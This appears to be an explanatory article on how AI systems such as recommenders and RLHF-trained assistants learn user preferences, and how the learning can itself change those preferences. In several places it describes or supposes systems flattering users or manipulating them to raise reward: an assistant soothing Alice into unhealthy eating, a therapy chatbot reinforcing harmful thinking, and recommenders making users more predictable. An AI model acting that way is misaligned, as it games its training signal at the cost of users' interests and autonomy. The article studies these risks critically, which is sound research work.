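# How user interaction shapes the preferences that AI systems learn and serve

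## The loop between a user and a system that learns from them

AI systems learn much of what people want from how people use them. A recommender system, the software that picks which posts, videos or songs a person sees next, learns from clicks and viewing time. A language-model assistant such as ChatGPT gets much of its manner from people who compared pairs of answers and marked the better one. Users' wants change partly because of what these systems show and say, though developers usually describe both kinds of learning as ways of finding out what users want. A listener whose music app keeps queuing ambient tracks may come to like ambient music, and the app will then record this as the listener's own taste. Research on this two-way influence draws on computer science, psychology, economics and philosophy, and much of the disagreement comes from people using the word "preference" for different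 things.

### Three senses of "preference"

A preference is a ranking of options, such as tea over coffee or one video over another. Economists often infer the ranking from a person's choices and call it a revealed preference. Survey researchers ask people what they prefer, and the answer is called a stated preference. Many philosophers care more about the ranking a person would endorse on reflection, with full information, enough time and no pressure to answer.

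Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips without quite noticing. Suppose the host offers a refill and the guest answers "just a few more". Judging by the guest's choices, the guest prefers eating to stopping, but the answer indicates a preference for a handful over another bowlful. On reflection, the guest would like the host to put the bowl in another room. A host who goes by the choices alone refills it out of kindness and makes the evening worse. But the host can't simply disregard eating as evidence of what guests want, because with a bowl of salad the three rankings might well agree.

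*Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) makes clear that choices, stated preferences and reflection are each unreliable on their own. For choices, it cites a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that, without some normative assumption, an observer cannot infer from behaviour both what a person wants and how rationally the person pursues it. The guest might want the chips, or might be trying to diet and failing. People may misreport their preferences when asked, and the wording of the question can change their answers. Reflection is hard to define. The usual conditions are calm and full information, yet some people feel that their truest wants surface when they are far from calm. Choosing the conditions already involves a meta-preference, which is a preference about which preferences to have.

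### From reactions to a target

A video platform may want contented users who come back for years, but that goal doesn't help an algorithm choose between two videos. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* explains that nobody has a good method for measuring how one recommendation affects a user's long-run happiness, whereas every item produces some immediate reaction, even if the user only scrolls past. Almost every large platform therefore ranks items chiefly by predicted engagement, meaning reactions such as clicks, comments and viewing time. YouTube predicted clicks until 2012, when it switched to expected watch time because misleading thumbnails had become so common.

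The social network X published code for its feed in January 2026. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported that a model adapted from the chatbot Grok now estimates the probability of each kind of reaction to each post. According to X's documentation, a post's final score is a weighted combination of those estimates. With invented weights of 1 for a like and 10 for a reply, a post with a 10% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply scores 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, while a post with a 25% chance of a like and no chance of a reply scores 0.25. If the engineers cut the weight on replies to 5, the second post ranks higher, even though the user hasn't changed.

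Assistants need another source, since a long answer does not come with a natural click. Developers show people two answers, A and B, to the same request and ask which is better. They then fit a reward model, which gives every answer a numerical score r, and the usual link between scores and judgements is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r(A) - r(B))))

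If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1 and the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.368), or about 0.73, so about 73 people in 100 should pick A. Fitting starts from people's choices and finds the gap. If 73 of 100 people picked A, the gap that makes this outcome most probable is the logarithm of 73/27, or about 1. Only the gap matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would fit equally well. In practice, a neural network computes the score r from the text, and training adjusts the network to make people's actual judgements as probable as possible. The network can then score answers that nobody has compared.

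The next stage uses reinforcement learning, which is why the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them in place of people, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, call the Bradley-Terry formula the most common model of human feedback and also "clearly wrong". The formula assumes that people's choices depart at random from how much they truly value each option, but these departures follow a pattern. People click on clickbait, eat the doughnut they had said they would refuse, and favour answers that flatter them. A model fitted to such judgements will give flattery a high score, and nothing in the data will mark this as a mistake.

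A standard reward model pools the judgements of many annotators, most of whom will never meet the eventual user. A personalised system also uses stored facts about the user, traits it has inferred, or a model trained on that user's feedback alone. This helps it stop suggesting steak recipes to a vegetarian, for example. The drawback is that the system now acts on the same person whose preferences define its goal. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot whose developers fit a reward model to the initial preferences of one user, Charlie, and then train the chatbot to score well on it over long simulated conversations. If Charlie begins by endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, they expect the chatbot to encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

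### The loop in four steps

Take the music app again, and a listener who has never paid much attention to jazz.

1. The system shows something: the app puts a jazz track in the queue.
2. The user reacts. The listener lets it play to the end, perhaps because she is cooking and her hands are wet.
3. The system updates its estimate of her taste and queues more jazz.
4. The user who reacts next time has changed. She has now heard a dozen jazz tracks, recognises a few players, and listens differently.

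The first three steps would fit any program that learns from data. The fourth has no counterpart in ordinary measurements like a thermometer's, which do not alter the weather. The change in the listener's taste may be small, and the system may not be its only cause, since the listener may also have a new friend who plays the saxophone. Franklin and colleagues stress that behaviour and preference influence each other, since people do what they like and also come to like what they have been doing.

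Suppose that over three months the share of jazz tracks a music app's listener plays to the end rises from 10% to 30%. The app may have got better at finding jazz she would have enjoyed all along, or she may have come to enjoy whatever jazz it plays. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*, see this ambiguity as the central problem, because once people have used an adaptive system for a while, one cannot know whether it serves them well or has changed them so that it appears to. This is true if the only evidence is the app's own logs, but a researcher could make some headway by comparing its users with similar listeners who did not get the recommendations.

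The best-known version of the worry that recommender systems change users' preferences comes from *Human Compatible* (2019), by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. He argues that an algorithm built to maximise clicks can do better than offering what the user already likes to click on. It can "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", which makes it easier to choose items that get clicks. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, quotes the passage, calls the claim bold and surprising, and asks what supports it. Russell's reasoning explains how changing users in this way would increase clicks, but measurement is needed to establish whether any actual recommender has done so.

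In 2022, Franklin and colleagues responded to this worry by proposing a field called Preference Science, with experiments in which preference itself is the main outcome. People who design "nudges", changes to a setting that steer behaviour without forbidding anything, often defend them on the ground that they influence only what people do. That defence is much weaker if behaviour feeds back into preference. The same point counts against Russell's own remedy, a machine whose sole objective is to realise human preferences, because the machine could meet its objective by altering those preferences. Franklin and colleagues' causal diagram links preference to behaviour, capability (people tend to prefer what they find easy) and the surroundings in which people choose. They also wanted the field to study what people think about how their preferences form. Someone might be happy to acquire a love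 of opera from a good teacher but object to acquiring it from subliminal messages. The article reports no experiment of its own, so it does not estimate the size of the effects in its diagram.

### The assumption of a fixed user

Most working systems leave the fourth step out. Their designers adopt the static-preference assumption that the user has one fixed set of preferences, which the system discovers and does not alter. Hardly anyone believes this describes people accurately. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) reject it based on decades of research, including work on preferences that people form as they are asked about them. They grant, however, that the assumption makes formal modelling possible.

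Assuming that a user's preferences stay fixed is very convenient. With one fixed reward function, the best policy is well defined as the one that collects the most expected reward over time. If the function can change halfway, one policy may be best under the person's preferences at the start and another under their preferences at the end, with no mathematical basis for choosing between them. Fixed preferences also let engineers combine judgements from March and September as evidence about the same scores, and check a model against old data.

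Assuming that people's preferences stay fixed probably does little harm when they are choosing a film for tonight, but the assumption can become unreliable within two weeks. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. They analysed 404 participants who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, including the same six scenarios shown twice. On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated scenario about 6 to 20% of the time, more often when each patient had some advantage over the other. Some of this must be noise from fatigue or lapses of attention, but some participants seem to have changed how they decided, for instance by considering fewer features of the patients in later sessions. Models trained to predict the answers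 had error rates 5 to 16% higher for the unstable participants than for the stable ones.

No AI system in the study tried to persuade participants, so their answers changed without a feedback loop. The researchers could also tell little from the choices alone about why a given person had switched, and the reason matters a great deal if a system is to act on the result.

### Alice's two requests

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard those instructions and help her order fast food.

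It is unclear what Alice wants. She is choosing fast food now. Her statements conflict, and the later one does not obviously cancel the earlier, since she made the earlier one with evenings like this in mind. Two messages are not enough to tell what she would endorse on reflection. The first request sounds more considered, but she may have made it in a panic after a bad night.

What changed her mind is a separate, causal question. She might just be hungry, as Kanwal and Tran cite studies in which hunger makes people more impatient. Her doctor might have told her that the danger has passed. Or the assistant might have changed her mind. In a second version of the story, the developers have trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and in training, soothing her worries about her health turned out to raise satisfaction more than steadily encouraging her to eat well. Alice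 ends up eating badly and is truly content, but she would have been horrified by this outcome when she made her first request. She could order the burger in the same words in all these cases. The cases differ in what she would have asked for if the assistant had done nothing.

Knowing why Alice changed her mind does not settle which request the assistant should honour. If she was only hungry, there is a strong case for the first request, because she made it to guard against hunger. Yet she is an adult ordering her own dinner, and an assistant that holds her to an old instruction overrides her when she is there to object. If the assistant changed her mind, that seems to weaken the case for the second request, but it may have done so by correcting a mistaken fear about her diet. Carroll and colleagues built a formal model, the Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP), that can represent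 her earlier and later preferences separately. The assistant still has to respond to the second message, and whether it refuses, complies or asks her what has changed, its developers have already taken a position on which request counts.

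## How asking for a preference helps to form it

An assistant that isn't sure what Alice wants for dinner can ask her. This leaves the decision with her, but the wording of the question may influence her answer. "Do you still want to eat well tonight?" brings her health to mind in a way that "Burger or pizza?" does not. The wording should make little difference if Alice already knows what she wants. Otherwise, she has to put an answer together from whatever occurs to her at that moment, which psychologists call a constructed preference. The classic evidence that people do this comes from experiments that didn't involve AI.

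### Choosing a bet and pricing it

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, ran three experiments with 261 male undergraduates. The students chose between paired bets, one with a higher probability of winning and the other with more to win. Later, they put a price on each bet separately.

In an invented example, a student is offered a 90% chance of $10 or a 30% chance of $30, each worth $9 on average. The student might choose the 90% bet, then price it at $8 and the 30% bet at $12. This is odd, because someone who prefers the first bet should value it at least as highly. Yet students who chose the likelier bet often did bid more for the other one. The two researchers later found the same reversals among experienced gamblers playing for real money in a Las Vegas casino.

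Lichtenstein and Slovic attributed the reversals to differences in how people price bets and how they choose between them. A price is a sum of money, so people setting one start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards for the bet's other features. Choosing has no natural starting point, so the amount to win counts for less. The same student can therefore rank the bets one way by price and another way by choice, and there is no obvious reason to trust one ranking over the other as a measure of what the student really prefers.

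### Arbitrary prices with sensible differences

Answers given in a single format can also depend on something irrelevant. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) reports six experiments in which people valued familiar products and simple experiences after encountering an arbitrary number, or anchor. The anchor strongly influenced the first valuation, even when it came from the participant's own social security number.

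Later valuations were much more orderly. Suppose one shopper offers $10 for an ordinary bottle of wine and $15 for a better one, while another offers $20 and $30. Both pay more for higher quality, and either would seem to have settled tastes. The anchor's arbitrary effect shows up only when someone compares shoppers who had different anchors. A system that sees only one user's answers, all given after the same opening question, can't make that comparison. MIT Media Lab's *Arbitrary Coherence in Behavioral Economics* describes preferences as malleable at first and "imprinted" once the person has made an initial decision.

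### Whether choosing changes what people like

If imprinting occurs, making a choice should have a lasting effect on a person's preferences, and psychologists have long tested for this. In the usual experiment, people rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate them all again. The chosen item's rating tends to rise and the rejected item's rating tends to fall. Early explanations were that people justify their decisions to themselves or infer their tastes from their own actions.

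In 2010, Chen and Risen pointed out that this pattern would appear even if nobody's preferences changed, because ratings are noisy. Suppose a woman's true liking is 6 out of 10 for poster X and 5 for poster Y, but she first rates both 5.5. She will probably choose X, because she likes it more. Her second ratings will average 6 and 5, so the gap between them will grow from 0 to 1 on average. The experimenter would attribute this growth to the choice, but the choice only revealed which poster she already preferred.

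Researchers can address this by adding a control group that rates the items twice before choosing. A choice can't affect ratings that people gave before it, so any gap between this group's two sets of ratings is the statistical artefact. Only a larger gap among people who chose after the first rating and before the second counts as real change.

"Choice blindness" experiments offer another test. People choose between two faces, and the experimenter secretly swaps the one they picked for the one they rejected. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that people noticed only 13% of the swaps as they happened in the original experiments, and that in later ones the false preference carried over into subsequent choices. Chen and Risen's objection can't easily explain this carryover, since it predicts that people will go back to the face they first liked. Researchers who secretly reversed people's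 answers on political questions also found that voting intentions shifted.

Choosing seems to change preferences, though not equally for everyone. According to the research that Kanwal and Tran review, this happens most often when the initial preference is weak or uncertain.

### Preferences that settle with practice

The economist Charles Plott proposed a rival account, the discovered preference hypothesis. On this view, people have consistent preferences but need practice to find them. Their first choices in an unfamiliar setting may be impulsive, but through repeated decisions with real consequences, they learn to choose what they want. Anchoring and preference reversals would then be mistakes due to inexperience.

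Both imprinting and discovery would make answers steadier over time. But two shoppers who began with different anchors should end up offering similar prices if they discover their preferences, and should each stay near their starting price if the first decision imprints a preference. Ariely and colleagues report that experience with a good did not weaken the effect of the anchor, and that market forces do not necessarily weaken it either. This is evidence against Plott's account for the goods they tested, though an experiment can't easily reproduce years of buying the same coffee.

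Each account probably fits some decisions. A person who has drunk the same coffee for ten years has had plenty of feedback and will probably name it however the question is worded. Plott's conditions for discovering a preference are mostly missing when someone compares two AI-written replies to a stranger's question about bereavement. She may never have faced such a choice, won't have to live with the result, and will never learn whether she chose well.

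Repetition can also tire people. Some participants in the kidney-allocation study came to consider fewer features. Keswani and colleagues point out that these participants may have been fatigued, which would make their early answers the better guide to their preferences, or may have worked out what mattered to them, which would make their later answers the better guide.

### The same rater on another day

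Reward models depend on raters, the people who compare or score AI answers for developers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a 2026 study, checked whether raters repeat their judgements. Ten participants judged the same pairs of AI answers twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier choices the second time. They favoured the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. In some of the other cases, they may have switched to "about the same", which the scale also allowed. Because "slightly better" judgements were so inconsistent, the researchers tested their models only on pairs where the rater had called one answer "much better".

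In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for repeated judgements in existing data, including PRISM, a public dataset in which about 1,400 people scored answers from 21 language models. In PRISM, they found 683 cases in which one person had scored two nearly identical exchanges. The two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in 136 of these cases (20%). One rater gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

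Few people have views about a greeting, and the team calls such scores non-attitudes, meaning answers from someone with no preference on the matter. They contrast these with the scores of a rater who gave a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 points once and 54 another time. The reply can look balanced or evasive, and the rater may have noticed a different side of it each time. A score that reflects no preference is best thrown out, but one that reflects a preference formed while rating still carries some information about what the rater cares about. Telling them apart takes guesswork, because the team had only the scores and the text, and a 10 for a greeting could also be a mistake.

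Wording had a large effect in a second dataset, PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful requests were. Some pairs of requests had the same meaning but different wording, and 17% of raters' judgements of these pairs differed by more than 30 points. One person gave a score of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rephrased version.

Less consistent raters also judged content to be less harmful, by about 13 points on average, and removing the most inconsistent ones reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency is biased towards leniency and will not average out. The scale may explain part of the link between inconsistency and leniency, since a rater who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers leave open whether filtering out inconsistent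 raters would produce a better reward model.

Wu's own experiment suggests that raters can lose track of which answer they chose by the next page. Fifty people compared pairs of AI answers and then explained each decision. In 200 trials, the explanation page presented the rejected answer as the chosen one, and participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps. One participant had chosen an answer linking Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. The participant was then shown the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, and praised it as specific and accurate.

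The experiment shows that a fluent explanation given a moment after a choice is poor evidence that the person had those reasons when choosing. However, the 91% is not an error rate for ordinary rating, where the software records the original choice and nobody swaps it. Participants in the experiment also had no side-by-side view to check against.

### What people say they value and what they reward

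If single judgements are unreliable, developers could ask people for their general priorities instead. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used PRISM to compare the two. Before chatting with any model, 1,396 participants used sliders to rate how important seven qualities were to them, including factuality, creativity and safety. Each participant then held about six conversations. Up to four models answered the opening message of each conversation, and the participant scored every answer.

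Length, which did not appear in the survey, was the feature most strongly associated with the scores. Among answers to the same message, one that was a standard deviation longer scored about 5.6 points higher out of 100, with the other measured features held equal. Lists and headings were associated with about 2 extra points, and refusal language with about 2 fewer. These are associations, and a longer answer may also contain more worth reading.

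The researchers then tested whether people who said they valued a quality also rewarded it more. They first used a text measure for each quality, such as the density of numbers and capitalised words for "factual and informative", and found a negligible average link of 0.09 points between priorities and rewards. The measures may have been at fault, because participants hardly saw number-heavy answers as more factual. When the researchers instead used other participants' impressions of each model, the average link rose to 0.93. People who gave factuality high priority tended to favour models that others found factual.

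Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones, while their relative priorities on the sliders did not predict that weight. An assistant would probably learn more about how long its replies should be by asking users about length than by asking whether they value helpfulness.

The slider ratings and written feedback did little to help predict an individual's choices. A model fitted to everyone's data ranked 65.8% of answer pairs correctly. Adding the slider ratings brought no detectable improvement, and adding a person's written feedback from other conversations improved accuracy by 0.13 percentage points. Using a better model with no personal information improved it by 1.11 points. The participants differed in stable ways, but six conversations were too few to determine what any one person wanted.

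People can score answers differently and still rank them the same way, as when a generous rater gives two answers 90 and 80 and a strict one gives them 50 and 40. Chen and colleagues found that weights fitted to each person improved predictions of that person's scores but not of how they ranked the answers. Collecting scores can therefore teach a system how a person uses the scale without teaching it which answer they would choose. This does not establish whether raters' scores would match their choices if researchers asked for each separately. In the early research on bets, ratings of attractiveness mostly followed the chance of winning, as choices did, and only prices followed the payoff, so a change of format can alter what people attend to but does not always do so.

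### When the display adds to the score

The damage a presentation effect does to a reward model is easy to calculate. Wu cites an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people preferred the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings to the leftmost by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position when asked for their reasons. The log-odds of an event with probability P are log(P/(1 - P)), so odds of four to one correspond to log-odds of log 4, or about 1.39.

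In the Bradley-Terry formula, the log-odds of choosing answer A over answer B equal the gap between their scores. Suppose A always appears on the favoured side of the screen, which adds a fixed amount b:

log-odds of choosing A = r(A) - r(B) + b

If a reward model is fitted without b, its estimate of the quality difference is the whole sum. Suppose A is the worse answer, with a true gap of -1, and b is 1.39. The sum is 0.39, so about 60% of people choose A and the reward model scores it above B. Adding more raters would bring the estimate closer to 0.39 rather than to the true gap.

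The reward model computes its scores from the text, so it cannot represent which side of the screen an answer appeared on. It can only give higher scores to features of the text that happen to be more common on the side raters favour. If raters favour the right, and a developer always places answers there from a new model that often uses bullet points, the reward model will overvalue bullet points. Reinforcement learning will then lead to more bullet points in answers that no rater has seen.

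Shuffling the sides removes most of this problem. If A and B are equally good, 80% of people choose A when it has the favoured side and 20% when it doesn't, which averages to the correct 50%. But if A is better by 1, the shares are 92% and 40%, which average to 66% and give a fitted gap of 0.66. The order is right, but the gap is a third too small. Recording the side and estimating its effect, b, separately would recover the full gap if the sides varied. If A was always on the right, there is no way to tell from the data how much of the 0.39 comes from its position on the screen.

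Nor does shuffling help with effects that belong to the text, such as a liking for length, because these move with the answer.

Shrunken score gaps are also hard to spot with the usual test, which measures the share of pairs a model ranks correctly. Wu trained reward models on a public dataset after reversing some of the labels at random. Reversing about 16% of the labels halved the average score gap in a small model, while halving it in a larger model took about 33%. Yet reversing 10% lowered the small model's share of correctly ranked pairs by only 0.9 percentage points. When 50% were reversed, the labels contained no information, but the model's scores still rose with response length.

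### Fitting the raters to the formula

Engineers usually respond to such errors by improving the formula. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) instead tried to change how the raters answer. Participants learned the scoring rules of a simple game in which a delivery vehicle moves around a grid, then compared pairs of short routes.

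The researchers considered two main formulas for how people might compare routes. One uses partial return, the total points collected along the route. The other uses regret, how far the route falls short of the best possible play. Suppose each move subtracts 1 point, a coin adds 1 and reaching the destination adds 50. The vehicle starts 10 moves away, so the best achievable total is 40. Three moves straight towards the destination score -3 and have no regret. Three moves in the opposite direction that pick up a coin score -2, but leave the vehicle 13 moves away with at most 37 points still to come, so the best achievable total falls to 35 and the regret is 5. People would therefore prefer the detour if they go by partial return and the direct route if they go by regret.

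The three interventions were displaying the relevant figure beside each route, teaching people to apply one of the formulas, and rewording the question. The researchers measured success by comparing how well the target formula predicted people's answers under each intervention with how well it predicted a control group's.

| Intervention | People in each group | Towards partial return | Towards regret |
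|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the figure | 39 to 43 | Clear shift (p < 0.01) | Clear shift (p < 0.01) |
| Teaching the formula | 10 | Clear shift (p < 0.01) | Clear shift (p < 0.01) |
| Teaching it in one game, testing in another | 10 | Clear shift (p < 0.01) | No shift |
| Rewording the question | 9 | Small shift (p < 0.05) | No significant shift |

Displaying the figure worked even though nobody told participants to use it. But displaying it has no practical use, because a developer who could calculate the figure would already know the reward function. Calculating regret in a new game seems to have tired participants. The rewording replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" In a version of the game with random teleportation, a question meant to steer people towards a third formula moved them significantly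 towards regret instead.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they changed only how people express their preferences, not the underlying reward function. This is plausible within the game. The researchers had set the points themselves, so they could check what a system learned from people's answers against those points. In most conditions, the system learned to play well more often than one trained on the control group's answers. However, answers that fitted a formula more closely did not guarantee better play. People who had learned to count points fitted that formula better, but the system trained on their answers did comparatively poorly.

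Outside the game there are no official points to check against. If a rater already has a firm view of what makes a good answer, training may help her express it, which improves the measurement. If she is still forming a view, the training supplies part of it. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another. A developer who tells all raters to read it as "informative" will get more consistent labels, but will also have decided that emotional support counts for less.

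## How systems infer preferences from ordinary use

Hiring raters to compare answers costs money, and the wording of the question can influence their judgments. People who use a product leave evidence of what they want without being asked. A deployed system records events such as clicks and messages, links them to an account, estimates what the user likes, and applies that estimate at the next visit. The estimate may be a sentence ("prefers short answers"), a list of numbers, or a change to the model itself.

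### What each signal can reveal

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Click or viewing time | What drew the user, and for how long | Whether the user was glad afterwards |
| Thumbs up or down | Approval or disapproval of the whole answer | Which part the user liked or disliked |
| Follow-up message | What to change, in the user's own words | Whether the request holds beyond this task |
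| Edit to a draft | The exact words the user replaced | Why, and which faults the user let pass |
| Stored memory | A want that lasts across conversations | Whether and when it still applies |

A user may give a five-paragraph answer a thumbs down because of one wrong date. Users who press neither button give no rating, and a model trained to collect thumbs-up can learn to get them by manipulation. Edits are more precise. If someone deletes "I hope this email finds you well" from five drafts, she probably dislikes the phrase, although changing "Tuesday" to "Thursday" only corrects a fact. *UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier methods that turn such edits into written descriptions of a preference and add them to later prompts.

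These signals often conflict. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people talk to four models side by side. Participants' ratings and the amounts they said they would pay identified the same favourite 72% of the time. Their behaviour, meaning which model they wrote to first and how much they typed, matched their explicit judgements only about 30 to 39% of the time, compared with about 25% by chance. The experiment required everyone to talk to all four models, so behaviour may have revealed less about their preferences than it would in ordinary use. Participants also found it more acceptable for a system to learn from ratings and stated preferences than to infer what they want from sources such as chat history or demographics (74 versus 53 on a 100-point scale).

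### Learning from the next message

Users often say what went wrong in their follow-up messages, which are plentiful but come without a score. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, address this by using the model's own ability to understand a complaint. They split each conversation into triples consisting of the context x (which includes the user's latest request), the model's answer y, and the user's next message o.

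In their example, a user asks for a YES or NO answer to the question "Is water wet?" The model answers "YES, water is wet." and the user replies, "I said YES or NO only." The researchers then put this reply into the original prompt, labelled as a future message that should guide the answer. They don't ask the model for a new answer. They compute how probable it now finds each token (a word or piece of a word) of the answer it already gave, and compare this with the probability it gave the token before:

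score = log p(y|x,o) - log p(y|x)

The method compares each token's probability before and after the complaint is added to the prompt, holding the preceding part of the answer fixed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of "YES" rises from 0.7 to 0.9. Its score is log(0.9/0.7), or about 0.25. If the probability of the comma that starts ", water is wet" falls from 0.6 to 0.05, the comma scores about -2.5.

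The update makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely given the original prompt alone, in proportion to the size of each score. Here it slightly reinforces "YES" and strongly discourages continuing after it. Over many conversations, the model should learn to answer as if it had known the complaint in advance. The method uses no rater or separate reward model.

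Follow-up messages unrelated to the answer usually have little effect on what the system learns. When a user who had asked for an email went on to ask for 27 times 4, the scores were close to zero. Some changes of subject scored slightly above zero, so they counted as mild approval. If the conversation ends, there is no follow-up message to learn from, whether the user left satisfied or gave up.

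The main test used WildFeedback, a subset of the WildChat collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. It contains about 3% of WildChat, selected for signs of feedback such as complaints and requests for revision. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on 14,000 of its conversations, which gave about 50,000 triples. Qwen3-8B improved from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval 2.0, where an AI judge compares answers, and from 83.9 to 85.0 on IFEval, which tests instruction following. Its scores for difficult prompts, creative writing and general knowledge also rose by 0.8 to 2.5 points.

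With 14,000 conversations drawn at random from WildChat, the same model scored only 50.7 on AlpacaEval and 84.5 on IFEval, and its score on difficult prompts, which cover mathematics and coding, fell from 14.0 to 13.4. So the method can work with ordinary conversations, but much of the benefit came from selecting conversations with clear feedback.

Learning from the follow-ups raised the smaller Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 46.1. Training it to imitate the logged answers instead cut the score to 18.9, so copying those answers does not explain the improvement. None of these benchmarks measured whether the people who had written the messages preferred the new answers.

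Kleine Buening and colleagues also show how the method could be seen as maximising the user's hidden reward, r(x, y), which is how good the answer is for that user. They assume that users favour replies that bring them more reward, with probabilities that grow exponentially with the reward. They also assume that the model revises its probabilities after seeing the reply as Bayes' rule prescribes. The score of a whole answer, averaged over the replies it might receive, is then

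average score = r(x, y) - log Z(x, y)

where Z is a normalising term. The researchers call these assumptions idealised, and Z adds a complication because it depends on the answer too. If one answer is better than another by the same amount whatever the user replies, log Z grows by that amount and the difference cancels. What is left measures how much the answer changes what the user is likely to say next, which isn't the same as how much the user values it.

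The user also replies after reading the answer, which may have changed what she wants. If an assistant talks her into wanting a cruise, her enthusiastic follow-up counts in the answer's favour. The formula has only one reward function for the user, so it cannot separately represent what she wanted before she read the answer.

The tests of adapting to individuals used simulated users. In one, Qwen3-8B both simulated a user who liked concise, casual and beginner-friendly summaries and judged the results. After 50 interactions, it chose the adapted model's answers over the original model's more than 85% of the time. The simulated user was instructed to comment briefly and only on the preferences in its profile, so its feedback was clearer than what most real users give.

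### Where to keep what the system has learned

Updating a whole model for every user is expensive, and most deployed assistants store information about the user as text. According to Kirk and colleagues, these assistants add custom instructions or summaries of earlier conversations to the prompt. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) counts personalised memory stores among the tools that give users some control over a model. If Alice's assistant has stored "Alice is trying to eat better", she can in principle read the line and delete it. But the line leaves unclear whether it applies on her birthday, and it stays in the prompt if she changes her mind and forgets it is there.

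Stated preferences may remain fairly stable. When participants in PRISM-X saw what they had written two years earlier about how AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences, though nearly half chose to edit it. Seeing their own words first may have encouraged them to agree.

UPSHIFT stores the preference as a direction in the model's internal activations, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text. Suppose a user asks for an explanation, then says "show the derivation". Wang and colleagues record the model's activations for its first reply and for a reply after the feedback, and subtract one from the other. They average these differences over the user's conversations to get a vector v. When the user asks something new, they add a small multiple of it to the activations:

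new activation = old activation + αv

The number α sets how strongly the vector influences the answer. Changes specific to one conversation should largely cancel in the average, while a change the user keeps requesting should remain. The model's weights stay the same and the prompt contains no history. This method handles poorly a user who asks for derivations in physics but not in cooking, because a single vector can't vary with the topic.

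Wang and colleagues tested UPSHIFT on 40 simulated users based on public LinkedIn profiles, with 60 conversations per user for each model. A language model given each user's profile then compared answers on new topics. The best version raised Qwen3-8B's average rating from 1364 to 1605 on the Elo scale used in chess, where a gap that size means winning about 80% of the time.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the gains come from each user's own vector, but their control experiment supports a weaker conclusion. When they replaced five users' vectors with those of other users, Qwen3-8B's Elo rating fell by only about 32 to 72 points, depending on the settings. The comparisons aren't strictly equivalent, but they suggest that much of the 241-point gain came from changes that most of the simulated users liked. Reversing the sign of a user's own vector made a much larger difference, about 240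 points in the best version.

### Individual training tested on the same people

PRISM-X is a stronger test of personalisation because its participants had supplied some of the training data themselves. They came from 52 countries and had scored AI answers for the PRISM dataset in 2023. Kirk and colleagues invited them back in 2025 to talk to four models without knowing which was which:

- a generic model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct
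- the same model after training on everyone's pooled PRISM judgements
- an individually trained version, which also learned ten vectors for each participant to place in front of the prompt
- a Llama model whose prompt described the participant, using either demographic facts alone or a written summary of their preferences as well

| Model | Chosen after first answer | Rating compared with generic model (out of 100) | Weekly price compared with generic model |
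|---|---|---|---|
| Individual training | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled training | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Description in prompt | 17.7% | -3.6 | -$0.22 |

Most of the benefit came from training on human judgements, whether individual or pooled. Individually trained models were rated about 1.5 points higher than the pooled model, a small but statistically significant difference. When participants ranked the models after full conversations, the two types did not differ significantly in how often they came first. One possible explanation is that people returned to the topics they had discussed in 2023, so the pooled model had already learned what people who ask those kinds of questions tend to like.

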